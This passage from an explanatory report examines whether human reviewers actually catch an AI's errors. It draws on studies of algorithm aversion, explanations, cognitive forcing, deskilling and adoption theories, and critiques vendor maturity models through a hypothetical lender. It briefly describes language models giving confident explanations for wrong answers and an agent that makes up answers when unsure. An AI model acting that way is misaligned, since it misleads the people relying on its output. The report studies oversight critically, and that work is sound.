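*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is useful for a company whose staff refuse to use a good system. It also means that a right to overrule the AI can make employees comfortable with it whether or not they use that right to correct its errors. If a lender adds an override button and its staff stop resisting the system, the lender still doesn't know whether they are catching the system's mistakes.

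### Explanations persuade people of wrong answers too

Many designers hoped that explanations would let people tell when to trust an AI, because a person who sees its reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments couldn't properly test this, because the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done best to always follow it.

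They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and gave each of them one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. On the reviews, participants could earn the larger bonuses only by doing better than the AI, so they couldn't earn them by always agreeing with it.

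People working with an AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. For beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone. Participants who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task.

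This null result came from two effects that cancelled out. Explanations tended to make participants more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. In the lender's terms, explanations raised f, meaning that people followed the AI more, largely regardless of whether it was right. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes there themselves.

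Bansal and colleagues then had the AI also give the case for the opposite answer when its confidence was low. Participants became less likely to agree with it on those items, as intended, but they weren't significantly more accurate, since a person who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer. Explanations written by a human expert didn't raise accuracy either, but on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

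A company that asks its staff whether an AI's explanations are helpful will probably hear that they are. A lender may have good reasons to want explanations, such as letting officers tell refused applicants what counted against them, but it should not treat the explanations as protection against the AI's errors unless it has tested that on its own files.

### Fluent answers from language models

Participants in Bansal's study saw highlighted words, whereas a language model can write a paragraph of reasons for any answer, in the same confident tone whether the answer is right or wrong.

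In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people questions to answer with the help of a language model's responses. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect responses, which confirms the older finding for language models. But participants relied less on incorrect responses when the model listed its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This partly revises the older view, because people do appear to use the content of an explanation if it gives them something to check.

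Longer explanations can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's judgements were more accurate when the researchers changed the wording to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low.

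Suppose the lender's AI writes a smooth paragraph that recommends refusing an applicant because of "irregular income". The officer can't tell from the quality of the prose whether the credit judgement is sound. If the paragraph referred to particular bank statements, she could check them. But opening them takes time, and she may not bother if the references have always been correct.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the 2025 experiments. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few cues that helped people. Their remaining errors may be harder to spot than the ones in these experiments.

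### Making people decide first

Another approach changes when people see the explanation rather than the explanation itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely think about individual explanations and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. They tested three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick decisions and make people think. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

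The researchers analysed results from 199 participants, who had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants picked the correct ingredient to replace.

| | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
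|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Same, with a forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The middle row shows that, on meals the AI got wrong, people with it were right an alarming 8% of the time, compared with about half the time for people without it. Forcing functions recovered a good part of that loss, but far from all.

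Forcing functions did not make participants more accurate overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people with a forcing function did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. For a lender, accepting that loss in exchange for better decisions when the AI is wrong is probably worthwhile if the AI's errors are costly and hard to reverse.

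People often cite the study when recommending that users commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but it supports forcing in general more strongly than it supports that particular design. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the 30-second wait may work as well as deciding first. Deciding first may also be why doctors in the clinical studies were slow to accept correct advice.

Waiting 30 seconds on each of 40 files would take an officer 20 minutes a day. Deciding first would take much longer, because the officer would have to read every file as though there were no AI. A lender that bought the system to save reading time would lose that saving.

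Users may also resist forcing designs. Participants rated them as significantly more complex than the simple designs, and across the experiment they tended to prefer and trust the versions with which they performed worst when the AI was wrong. However, the average differences in liking and trust between the two groups of designs were small and could be due to chance. On a stricter measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement ingredient, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues worried that such features would widen the gap between those people and everyone else.

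### Confidence scores and training

Showing the AI's confidence takes almost no time and users accept it easily, but it is less clear whether it helps. Bansal's participants, given only a recommendation and a confidence score, did better than either the AI or people working alone. However, no group saw the recommendation without the score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the score's effect. In the experiment with meals, adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure made no significant difference, and the meta-analysis found no significant difference either.

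Confidence scores also have to be accurate, as they do when a lender uses them to split cases. The scores from the system that judged reviews were unreliable until Bansal and his colleagues corrected them against known answers.

Training has a mixed record. Buçinca and her co-authors note that interventions at the moment of decision have improved diagnoses more than courses that teach doctors about their biases. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise found that instructions don't prevent automation bias. A general warning that "the AI can make mistakes" may only lower f, so that officers reject more of its good advice along with the bad.

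Lee and See's account suggests that training people to recognize where a system fails would be more promising. The lender could give officers old applications with known outcomes, show them the AI's recommendations, and let them discover that it is much weaker on self-employed applicants. Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which may be how those judging book reviews came to discount the AI's mistakes. None of the experiments above tested such training directly. The training would take officers away from their work for some hours, and the lender would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

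### Losing the skill to check

All these remedies assume that the person can still do the task herself. Bainbridge doubted that this would last. She argued that skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may have lost her skill by the time she has to take over. The operator is also likely to take over in unusual conditions, when the task requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

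*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the first evidence from medical AI that doctors may lose skill after working with it. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and compared only colonoscopies performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

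The effect may still have causes other than lost skill. The patients before and after were different, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI. Something else at the centres may have changed in the same months. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may have been paying less attention because they had grown used to the AI's help, which would be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

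If the lender's officer became less skilled, P (the share of applications that only the officer gets right) would fall, and even perfect judgement about when to trust the AI would add less.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Handing control back from time to time also helps operators stay attentive, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as a well-established way to prevent complacency.

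Practice on live cases reduces accuracy somewhat. If the officer is right on 77% of files with the AI and 60% without it, deciding a tenth of the files alone would lower her overall accuracy to 75.3%. She could avoid most of this loss by writing down her own decision on those files, then looking at the AI's recommendation before the applicant gets an answer.

New staff are a harder problem. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. The doctors in Poland had learned to find adenomas without an AI. An officer who joins the lender next year may never have judged an application by herself, so the lender would have to teach her on old files with the AI switched off before it could expect her to notice the AI's mistakes.

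## What do theories of technology acceptance assume about the people who use AI?

People can trust an AI too much or too little only once they have started using it. Theories of technology acceptance try to explain why some people start using a new system and others don't. Researchers developed the best-known theories for office software, long before today's AI. Surveys of employees' willingness to use AI often draw on questions from these theories.

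### Useful and easy to use

The technology acceptance model explains a person's use of a system by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which she believes the system would improve her job performance. Perceived ease of use is the degree to which she believes using it would be free of effort. These beliefs shape her intention to use the system, which in turn leads to use. Perceived ease of use may also increase use indirectly, by making the system seem more useful. The model predicts that the lender's officers will open the AI more often if they expect it to help them with applications, and somewhat more often if its screens are simple.

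Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, wrote six survey questions for each belief and tested them in two studies with a total of 152 users and four computer programs. In the first study, the correlation with how much people said they used a program was 0.63 for usefulness and 0.45 for ease of use (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the second, the correlation with how much people expected to use a program was 0.85 for usefulness and 0.59 for ease of use. The same people reported both their beliefs and their actual or expected use, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is.

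*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) followed users over time. After 14 weeks, intention and usage correlated at 0.63, and perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions. Ease of use had a small effect that faded. A later test of the model on an email system, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, replaced self-reported usage with measured usage. This improved the measurement, but researchers were still trying to explain use.

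### Four influences and four moderators

By 2003 there were at least eight competing models. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) compared them using data from 215 people and combined them into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). The theory includes four main influences on whether people accept and use a technology.

| Influence | What the person believes | Example at the lender |
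|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system will help me do my job better | "The AI will help me get through my files" |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | "I can find the recommendation at a glance" |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | "My manager expects me to use it" |
| Facilitating conditions | My organisation supports my use of it | "Somebody will help me if it crashes" |

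Performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence affect a person's intention to use AI. Facilitating conditions affect use directly, since an officer who intends to use the AI still can't if it won't run on her computer.

Four moderators also make these influences stronger or weaker: gender, age, experience with the system, and whether use is voluntary. For example, the theory predicts that performance expectancy influences men more, particularly younger men. In the older models, pressure from other people affected intentions only where use was compulsory, and the effect faded with experience. So if the lender orders its officers to use the AI, the order should influence their intentions most at the beginning.

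When Venkatesh et al. compared the older models, beliefs about performance were the strongest predictor of intention in both voluntary and compulsory settings. Intention predicted use about equally well in both. UTAUT itself accounted for about 70% of the variation in people's intentions and about half in their use. A lender that wants to know whether its officers will use a new system could reasonably start with UTAUT.

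### Why organisations adopt

The technology-organization-environment (TOE) framework explains adoption by the whole firm and groups the influences on a firm into three contexts. Researchers often credit the framework to Tornatzky and Fleischer, who edited the 1990 book in which it appeared, but DePietro, Wiarda and Fleischer wrote the chapter, according to TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework* page.

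- The technological context covers the technologies available to the firm, including their advantages over what it already has, their complexity and their fit with its existing systems.
- The organisational context covers the firm's size, structure, communication and spare resources.
- The environmental context covers competitors, business partners, technology suppliers, government and regulation.

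The lender's directors might buy the AI because a rival answers applicants within minutes, their own software can supply the data, and they have money left in the budget. They might wait if they were unsure what the law allowed.

*Operationalizing the Technology-Organization-Environment (TOE) Framework* (2026), a preprint, draws on 45 earlier studies to compile 14 variables that researchers have tested repeatedly. In one of those studies, Kuan and Chau examined 575 small firms and found that five of six TOE factors distinguished firms that exchanged business documents electronically from those that did not. According to the preprint, the important factors differ between technologies, industries and countries, so that result may not hold for AI. Many TOE studies also rely on one person per firm to report both the causes of adoption and the adoption itself.

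Individual employees play little part in the framework. *Integrated technology-organization-environment (T-O-E) taxonomies for technology adoption* (2017) makes this criticism and adds individual and task factors from other theories, including UTAUT. The original framework treats the officers' skills mainly as a resource that the lender has or lacks. A law requiring an officer to review every refusal would count as part of the environment, making the lender more or less likely to buy the AI. The framework does not address whether the officer's review would help.

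### Trust as a cause of use

Many AI versions of these theories add trust to Davis's two beliefs, usually as a cause of use that managers should try to increase. In Yalcinkaya and Bidwell's review, trust was the factor that studies most often found to predict AI adoption, ahead of fear of losing one's job.

According to the review, an organisation can strengthen trust by showing employees that the system is reliable and accurate, making the system's decisions more transparent, or choosing a system that seems responsive, personal and human-like. Trust can also spread between colleagues, so the review suggests that employees who are enthusiastic about AI can encourage others to use it.

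An officer learns more about the AI from some of these methods than from others. An honest record of its accuracy helps her tell a good system from a bad one. The AI's friendly manner doesn't help her do this, because it can be just as friendly when it is wrong. Enthusiastic colleagues help only if they know where the AI fails. Transparency could help, but the explanations in Bansal's experiments didn't raise overall accuracy. If the lender raises trust in ways like these, its officers may follow the AI more often without getting better at judging when they should.

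In *Towards Human-AI Symbiosis*, Smit, Eybers and van der Merwe (2024) offer a "sociotechnical" framework, covering people and organisations as well as technology. They combine TOE with Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which people learn about an innovation, form an attitude to it, decide whether to adopt it, implement it, and then confirm or reconsider their decision. In an earlier survey of analytics and AI experts, the group identified lack of trust as one of the main barriers to adoption. They concluded that organisations that ensure fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability will see more adoption.

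The researchers developed the framework at a carmaker's IT hub in South Africa, where four focus groups of six people judged it a useful high-level guide. This is some evidence that managers can understand it, but it doesn't show that it raises adoption or improves decisions. Smit and colleagues call for organisations to preserve human control over AI, and data scientists in the groups wanted staff to learn its limits as well as its benefits. In the last stage, the organisation measures business value, the level of adoption and whether it has met its goals. The lender would learn whether its officers catch the AI's errors only if it had made catching them one of its goals.

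### Shallow and deep use

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to policy and business, divides AI adoption into three stages in *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025): no adoption, shallow use and deep use. Shallow users turn to AI occasionally for simple, low-stakes tasks such as summarising a document. In deep use, the organisation builds AI into its core work, including complex decisions. Motivation, capability and trust move people from one stage to the next. Each has its own obstacles, such as habit, awkward software or a fear that AI makes one's expertise worthless.

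BIT separates depth from frequency, which is an improvement on counting log-ins. An employee who drafts emails with AI all day is still a shallow user if the rest of their work hasn't changed. But depth measures how much of the work depends on the AI, not how well people use it. In one of BIT's examples of deeper adoption, AI resolves a customer support team's common queries and people handle only the exceptions. At the lender, a similar change could move the officer from in the loop to on the loop, or leave some files with no human check.

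BIT also describes professionals who accept AI for screening CVs but resist using it to choose the successful candidate, and treats this as hesitation that keeps them at the shallow stage. It names approving a financial product as a task where employers may have to work harder to encourage adoption. A loan officer who resists may be showing algorithm aversion, or she may have noticed that the AI is bad at judging self-employed applicants. The lender can't know whether her reluctance is a barrier to remove until it tests the AI on those applicants.

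### The same use, different decisions

The outcome in these theories is the intention to use a system, the decision to buy it, or how much people use it. For a tool whose output may be wrong, none of these outcomes shows whether people use it well.

Suppose four of the lender's officers each handle 100 applications, with an AI that gets 80 right. The first follows every recommendation. The second, an unrealistic ideal, rejects exactly the 20 wrong ones. The third rejects 20 at random. The fourth never opens the AI and is right 60% of the time. An officer can only approve or refuse an applicant, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and rejecting a right one always produces a mistake.

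| Officer | Files on which she used the AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Rejects only the wrong ones | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Never uses the AI | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The officer who rejects at random rejects 16 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones, which leaves her with 80 − 16 + 4 = 68 correct decisions. A usage report would give the first three officers the same score, even though the best makes no mistakes and the worst makes 32. Counting how often they follow the AI doesn't distinguish the best from the worst either, since both follow it 80 times.

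A survey might even give the less careful officer the higher score. The standard questions on perceived usefulness cover whether the system helps people work faster, be more productive and do their job more easily. An officer who has stopped reading the files can truthfully agree with all of that, while one who checks every recommendation against the payslips may say that the AI saves her little time. The questions also cover effectiveness and job performance, but they record only each officer's own opinion of these.

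Decisions can therefore get better or worse as use of the AI rises. If the lender persuades the fourth officer to start using the AI and she follows all its advice, her accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. If a campaign to build trust persuades the careful officer to stop checking, her accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. A manager who tracks how often officers follow the AI would see both changes as progress.

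### The case for studying uptake

Defenders of these theories can reply that they do what they were designed to do. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw wanted to help managers with "underutilized computer technology". Use was a fairly sensible measure of success for email, because a person who sends a message can usually see whether she has sent the right one. It is a less sensible measure for an AI that assesses loan applications, because the loan officer can't tell from the AI's recommendation whether the assessment is right.

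Under-use is also a loss, as the fourth officer shows. BIT describes an experiment in which participants earned money for correct answers and strongly preferred a human's help to an AI's, even when the AI was more accurate. When they instead started with $10 and lost 50 cents for every mistake, they valued the AI's help as much as the human's. In a pilot in hospital emergency departments, nudges that included comparisons with colleagues raised the use of an AI decision aid from 21% to 39%. If the aid improves on doctors' unaided decisions, patients are worse off when their doctors ignore it, but the rise in use doesn't establish that the aid is an improvement.

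Of these AI frameworks, BIT's comes closest to a model in which trust matches the system's reliability. It distinguishes trust, a person's subjective judgement, from trustworthiness, which an organisation can measure by evaluating the system's performance. BIT advises leaders to check that the AI reliably meets their needs before they encourage staff to trust it. It aims for "sceptical trust", in which people rely on AI confidently but critically. It expects thorough evaluation, including publicising what didn't work, to encourage this kind of trust.

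This is good advice, but it mostly addresses trust in the system as a whole, and an officer also needs to know when to doubt a particular recommendation. BIT's own experiment with chatbots on UK government web pages suggests that scepticism is harder to produce than trust. Adding a chatbot raised people's trust in AI by 7 to 13 percentage points, and mentioning the risks of AI made no difference to their trust.

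Researchers could keep most of the existing theory and change the outcome they measure. They could study whether training, a manager's expectations or a belief in the AI's usefulness makes officers more likely to keep their own correct judgements (s) and adopt the AI's correct advice (t).

### The four questions

Theories of technology acceptance measure opinions, not how well the person, the AI and the two together perform. For instance, "relative advantage" is a person's or firm's belief that the new system is better than the old one. BIT's advice is more useful here. Evaluating the AI before deployment would show the lender how it performs alone, and a pilot that assessed effectiveness could show how officers perform with it. The lender would still need to measure how officers perform without it.

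The theories focus on people using AI too little. BIT also warns against overreliance, citing early research, often with small samples, that links frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking. It recommends that leaders monitor the risk as adoption deepens and avoid "premature restrictions". That seems reasonable for a team that summarises documents, but a lender has more reason to set limits before it starts, because monitoring would find problems only after they had affected applicants.

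**Time, skill and authority.** UTAUT's facilitating conditions and BIT's "capability" both concern support for using the system. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell likewise recommend training as one of the best ways to increase use, along with a clear division of responsibilities. The lender could help its officers use the AI by providing courses, a help desk and well-designed software, yet still prevent them from checking it by giving each officer four minutes per file and a manager who frowns on overrides.

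**Checking that oversight catches errors.** The TOE preprint lists limited measurement after adoption and underdeveloped governance variables among the gaps in TOE research. In BIT's roadmap, organisations monitor adoption rates and act where uptake has stalled. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell come closer to a check on oversight by describing Gupta and Garg's proposal that AI agents record the inputs, policies, exceptions and approvals behind each decision. The lender could have a second officer review a sample of these records. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell also present the records as a way to move from a human in the loop towards more autonomy for the AI. That would be risky if the lender counted only approvals, because an officer who approved everything without reading it would make human review seem unnecessary.

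## What roles do company playbooks and maturity models give to people?

Theories of acceptance are meant to explain why people take up AI, while playbooks and maturity models are guides for managers on how to spread it through a company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell the computing power and AI tools that their playbooks recommend, and consultancies sell help with reaching the next stage of a maturity model. These publishers have also seen many customers try to adopt AI, so their advice may well be good. But a company that follows one of these documents also accepts its publisher's idea of progress.

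### What counts as progress

AWS (2025) sorts organisations into four levels in its maturity model for generative AI and assesses them on business, people, governance, platform, security and operations. Microsoft's model for AI agents has five levels, numbered 100 to 500. In *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model*, Microsoft tells companies to rate themselves separately in five areas instead of calculating one overall score.

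The other two models come from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) and the advisory firm Forvis Mazars. *Building Enterprise AI Maturity* (Weill, Woerner and Sebastian, 2024) presents CISR's four stages, and *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, Sebastian and colleagues, 2025) updates them. Forvis Mazars' *Building Enterprise-Ready AI* (2025) has five levels.

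| Model | Stages | The highest stage |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Envision, Experiment, Launch, Scale | Many departments use AI applications built from shared parts, with "automated governance mechanisms" |
| Microsoft's *Pillar 3* and *Pillar 5* | Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable, Efficient | An "agent-first enterprise" with "predictive and self-optimizing" operations |
| Woerner and colleagues | Four, including building pilots (stage 2) and scaling AI ways of working (stage 3) | Financial performance well above the industry average, as in stage 3 |
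| Forvis Mazars | Five, ending in "Full Autonomy" | AI that works "with very limited, or without, human intervention" |

Forvis Mazars openly equates maturity with less human involvement, although it calls its top two levels "more aspirational than realistic currently".

Microsoft is more careful, since its controls are supposed to grow along with the agents' autonomy. It still describes the aim as "safe progression toward more advanced and autonomous AI agents", and its *Pillar 2* puts "manual, human-led processes with no workflow redesign" at the bottom of the scale. But it warns companies at level 400 against automating so much that their systems become hard to understand or modify, and advises them to keep people with operational expertise, much as Bainbridge did for industrial plants.

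The AWS levels mostly measure how widely a company uses AI, from no formal projects to many applications in many departments. A lender could reach the highest of the four levels while its officers still decided every loan request. AWS says that "no single level is inherently superior or inferior", because the right level depends on the organisation's goals. That is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with the instructions for moving up that follow each of the first three levels.

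Less human involvement can be progress. If the AI alone makes better decisions than the officer and the AI together, the lender should consider taking the officer out of those decisions. But a maturity model assumes in advance that less involvement is better, while the lender can only learn by testing whether more or less would improve its decisions. If the lender finds that its AI is bad at judging self-employed applicants and gives those files back to its officers, its decisions improve but it moves down the Forvis Mazars scale.

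Some evidence supports the CISR model. Companies in the first two stages performed below their industry's financial average and companies in the last two performed well above it, with the greatest gain between stages 2 and 3. Scaling AI may not have caused the better results, since profitable companies can more easily afford to scale it. Financial performance is also a weak test of oversight. A lender that answers applicants within minutes could win customers from its rivals while wrongly refusing more people than before.

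### Sponsors, champions and owners

People appear in these documents mainly as those who lead, build, promote or use AI. Microsoft lists seven roles that a company should define:

- an executive sponsor, who sets the direction and removes obstacles
- a business owner for each agent, who is responsible for its value and adoption
- a centre of excellence, which sets standards and helps teams to meet them
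- platform and IT leads
- security, risk and compliance partners
- an operations and support lead
- champions, who help colleagues and build their confidence

None of these roles includes reading an agent's individual outputs. The operations lead comes closest, monitoring incidents and performance and deciding when to pause, roll back or retire an agent. At the lender, this person might switch off the AI after a run of complaints but would not notice one misread payslip.

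The business owner's role also contains a conflict of interest. Microsoft makes this person responsible for getting staff to adopt the agent and for handling escalated business decisions about it. A loan officer who thought the agent was refusing good applicants would have to raise the problem with the person responsible for getting loan officers to use it.

The loan officer appears mostly as an employee to train and encourage. Microsoft says that in a mature company, "employees understand when to rely on agents and when to apply human judgment", which is close to a definition of appropriate reliance. But the same list of characteristics includes measuring "adoption, confidence, and sentiment", none of which shows whether employees rely on agents at the right times. Microsoft advises companies at level 400 to use data on adoption and sentiment to prepare for more autonomous agents. An officer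 who trusted the AI too much would report high confidence, which would strengthen the case for giving it more autonomy.

AWS's roles are similar, with more emphasis on engineers. In its model, AWS asks for AI champions, specialist teams, a committee to review AI projects and a matrix that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The *People perspective* section of an earlier AI adoption framework, which AWS (2024) now marks as "for historical reference only", covered recruiting specialists, training staff and changing the culture. In that section, AWS claimed that AI "enriches, supplements, or even augments human labor", but did not describe anyone who checks what the AI produces. It did ask companies to let concerns about AI influence their decisions, which would help an officer who had noticed a pattern of bad refusals.

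MIT Sloan, summarising the CISR research, expects that companies will have to overcome "human resistance" as well as technological complexity. Some of that resistance may be well founded.

### A process for checking, without proof that it works

AWS's third level, Launch, has the most explicit requirement for human review. A company must have defined "a human-in-the-loop process for AI decisions". The lender could meet this with a flowchart that routes every recommendation through an officer's screen, without finding out whether she catches any errors.

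A better opportunity comes one level earlier, at Experiment, where AWS tells companies to set success criteria for each trial project and then evaluate whether the project met them. One of the lender's criteria could be that the officer and the AI together make better decisions than either does alone. But AWS lets the company choose the criteria, and its own advice focuses on return on investment. A lender that followed that advice might count the hours its officers saved without checking which applicants they refused.

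AWS's main worry at this point is that trials never reach production. It cites an article in CIO, a magazine for technology executives, which claims that 88% of AI pilots don't. AWS's *Navigating the generative AI journey* (2026) starts from the same problem. But the lender would be right to end a pilot if it showed that officers made worse decisions with the AI than without it, even though that pilot would then count as a failure.

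Microsoft comes closer to asking for evidence. It says companies that measure value well report "decision quality", among other things, and use measured outcomes to decide whether to expand or retire an agent. Under its governance model, companies also track agents' error rates from level 300. Yet if decisions improved after the AI arrived, that would show only augmentation, and the AI might have done better still by itself. None of AWS's four levels requires comparing the person alone, the AI alone and both together, and neither do Microsoft's criteria for governance or culture.

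Two lenders could both register their agents, classify them by risk, log every action and set up an AI council. Microsoft's governance table would give them the same level even if officers at one caught half of the AI's errors and officers at the other approved everything unread. Microsoft warns about "governance theater", meaning formal processes that add work without reducing risk, and recommends measuring the value of governance to avoid it. It doesn't explain how a company would do that for human review.

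Some of Microsoft's other advice is more useful for finding errors. Microsoft recommends regular bias audits with varied test cases, which could reveal that an AI treats applicants from one district unfairly. It also describes an agent that makes up answers when it is unsure, and proposes clear thresholds for handing such cases to a person. This approach is similar to splitting cases by the AI's confidence and is just as weak against errors the AI makes confidently.

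In Microsoft's guidance, people move further from individual decisions as agents do more of the work. *AI agent adoption* describes "automation agents" that manage complex processes "with minimal oversight" and therefore need "rigorous governance". In *Agentic Transformation Patterns*, once an agent carries out work instead of assisting with it, the "human oversees outcomes". *Becoming a Frontier Firm* calls the result "AI-operated but human-led". This approach suits lending poorly, because a person who oversees only outcomes never learns which refusals were wrong.

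### Sorting decisions by stakes

A common rule is to automate low-stakes decisions, have people review the AI's recommendations on medium-stakes ones, and leave high-stakes decisions to people. Kandikatla and Radeljić's advice to match oversight to risk is a version of this rule. Microsoft applies a similar idea to agents, with light controls on those that help one employee and strict controls on those that perform critical work. Teams can approve low-risk agents themselves.

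Managers can apply the rule before they have any performance data, and it reserves expensive human attention for decisions that could do serious damage. It also gives the people with the most to lose a person to talk to. But it rests on the unstated assumption that people make better decisions than the AI when more is at stake.

Suppose the lender sorts 100 applications by the size of the loan. Many of its small loans go to people with irregular incomes, and the officer is good at reading their letters and bank statements. Most of its large loans go to salaried people with long credit histories, which the AI handles well. As before, the officer alone gets 70 of the 100 right and the AI alone gets 80.

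| Size of loan | Applications | AI alone | Officer alone | Officer reviewing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 28 right | 32 right | – |
| Medium | 30 | 25 right | 20 right | 24 right |
| Large | 30 | 27 right | 18 right | – |

Under the rule, the AI decides the small loans, and the officer reviews the medium ones and decides the large ones. The lender gets 28 + 24 + 18 = 70 loans right, no more than it would without the AI. If the officer instead decided the small loans and the AI decided the rest, the lender would get 32 + 25 + 27 = 84 right.

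The rule looks worse when the cost of each mistake is counted. If a wrong decision costs the lender $100 on a small loan, $300 on a medium one and $1,000 on a large one, mistakes cost $15,000 in total when loans are sorted by stakes, $5,700 when the AI decides everything and $5,300 with the better split. Most of the difference comes from the large loans, where mistakes are most expensive and the rule leaves decisions to the weaker decision-maker.

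The rule would work well if, for example, the officer got 29 of the 30 large loans right, because then she should decide them. So the lender can judge from a loan's size how much a mistake matters, but it can find out who makes fewer mistakes only by testing. It can still use the stakes to decide how thorough that test should be and how much to spend on a second check.

There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a person on important decisions. A lender, for example, may want an officer to hear the applicant out and answer for the result, even if the AI is more accurate. In that case the lender should say so, and perhaps have the officer explain and review the AI's decisions instead of deciding alone. The law may also require a person to take part.

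It also matters whose stakes count. A $500 loan is minor for the lender, but the applicant may need it to repair the car she drives to work. Small decisions also add up. An AI that decides thousands of small loans can refuse an entire group of people before anyone looks at the pattern. Microsoft suggests classifying agents by their "blast radius", or how much damage they could do, which is better than looking at one decision at a time.

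### Where practitioners would spend the money

Some researchers have tried to give people a larger place in these frameworks. Tavantzis, Lambiase and colleagues developed one for software companies in the early stages of adopting AI in *From Challenge to Change* (2025). They reviewed research on organisational change, added material from interviews with practitioners, and identified nine dimensions, including leadership, communication, governance and ethics, and "up-skilling". They argue that existing models of organisational change do not address over-reliance on AI.

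The researchers also asked 105 people to divide an imaginary $100 among the nine dimensions by how important they thought each was. Up-skilling received the most, at 15.2%, just ahead of designing an AI strategy at 15.1%. Tavantzis and colleagues conclude that organisations put procedures such as strategy first, while "human-centered guardrails remain comparatively underdeveloped".

The two top figures support this only weakly. An even split would have given each dimension about $11, and the other seven still averaged just under $10. The top choice is also about people, but training can mean anything from writing better prompts to recognising the kinds of files on which the AI fails, and only the second would make the lender's officers better reviewers. People may also divide imaginary money differently from how their employers spend real money.

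Tavantzis and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that software companies adopt AI tools mainly because the tools fit how their teams already work. If that holds for lenders, it creates a problem for oversight, because forcing functions such as Buçinca's work by interrupting people. An officer may prefer a tool that puts its recommendation at the top of the file and lets her approve it with one click, and her managers will find that tool easier to introduce.

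Vendors' surveys need more caution. Microsoft's *Agent Readiness* draws on a Microsoft-commissioned survey of 500 "decision-makers and influencers" at organisations exploring or adopting AI agents. It uses the results to support advice in five areas much like those in Microsoft's maturity model, and directs readers to an online assessment. Microsoft sells agents, and the survey doesn't cover companies that considered them and decided against adopting them. Executives can also report whether their company has a policy on human review, but they are badly placed to know whether reviewers read what they are given.

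### The four questions

Company playbooks and maturity models call for some of the right figures, but none calls for measuring how well staff do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. AWS asks for the return on investment from each trial, and Microsoft asks for error rates and decision quality. A company could report all of these without learning how well its staff or the AI would do alone.

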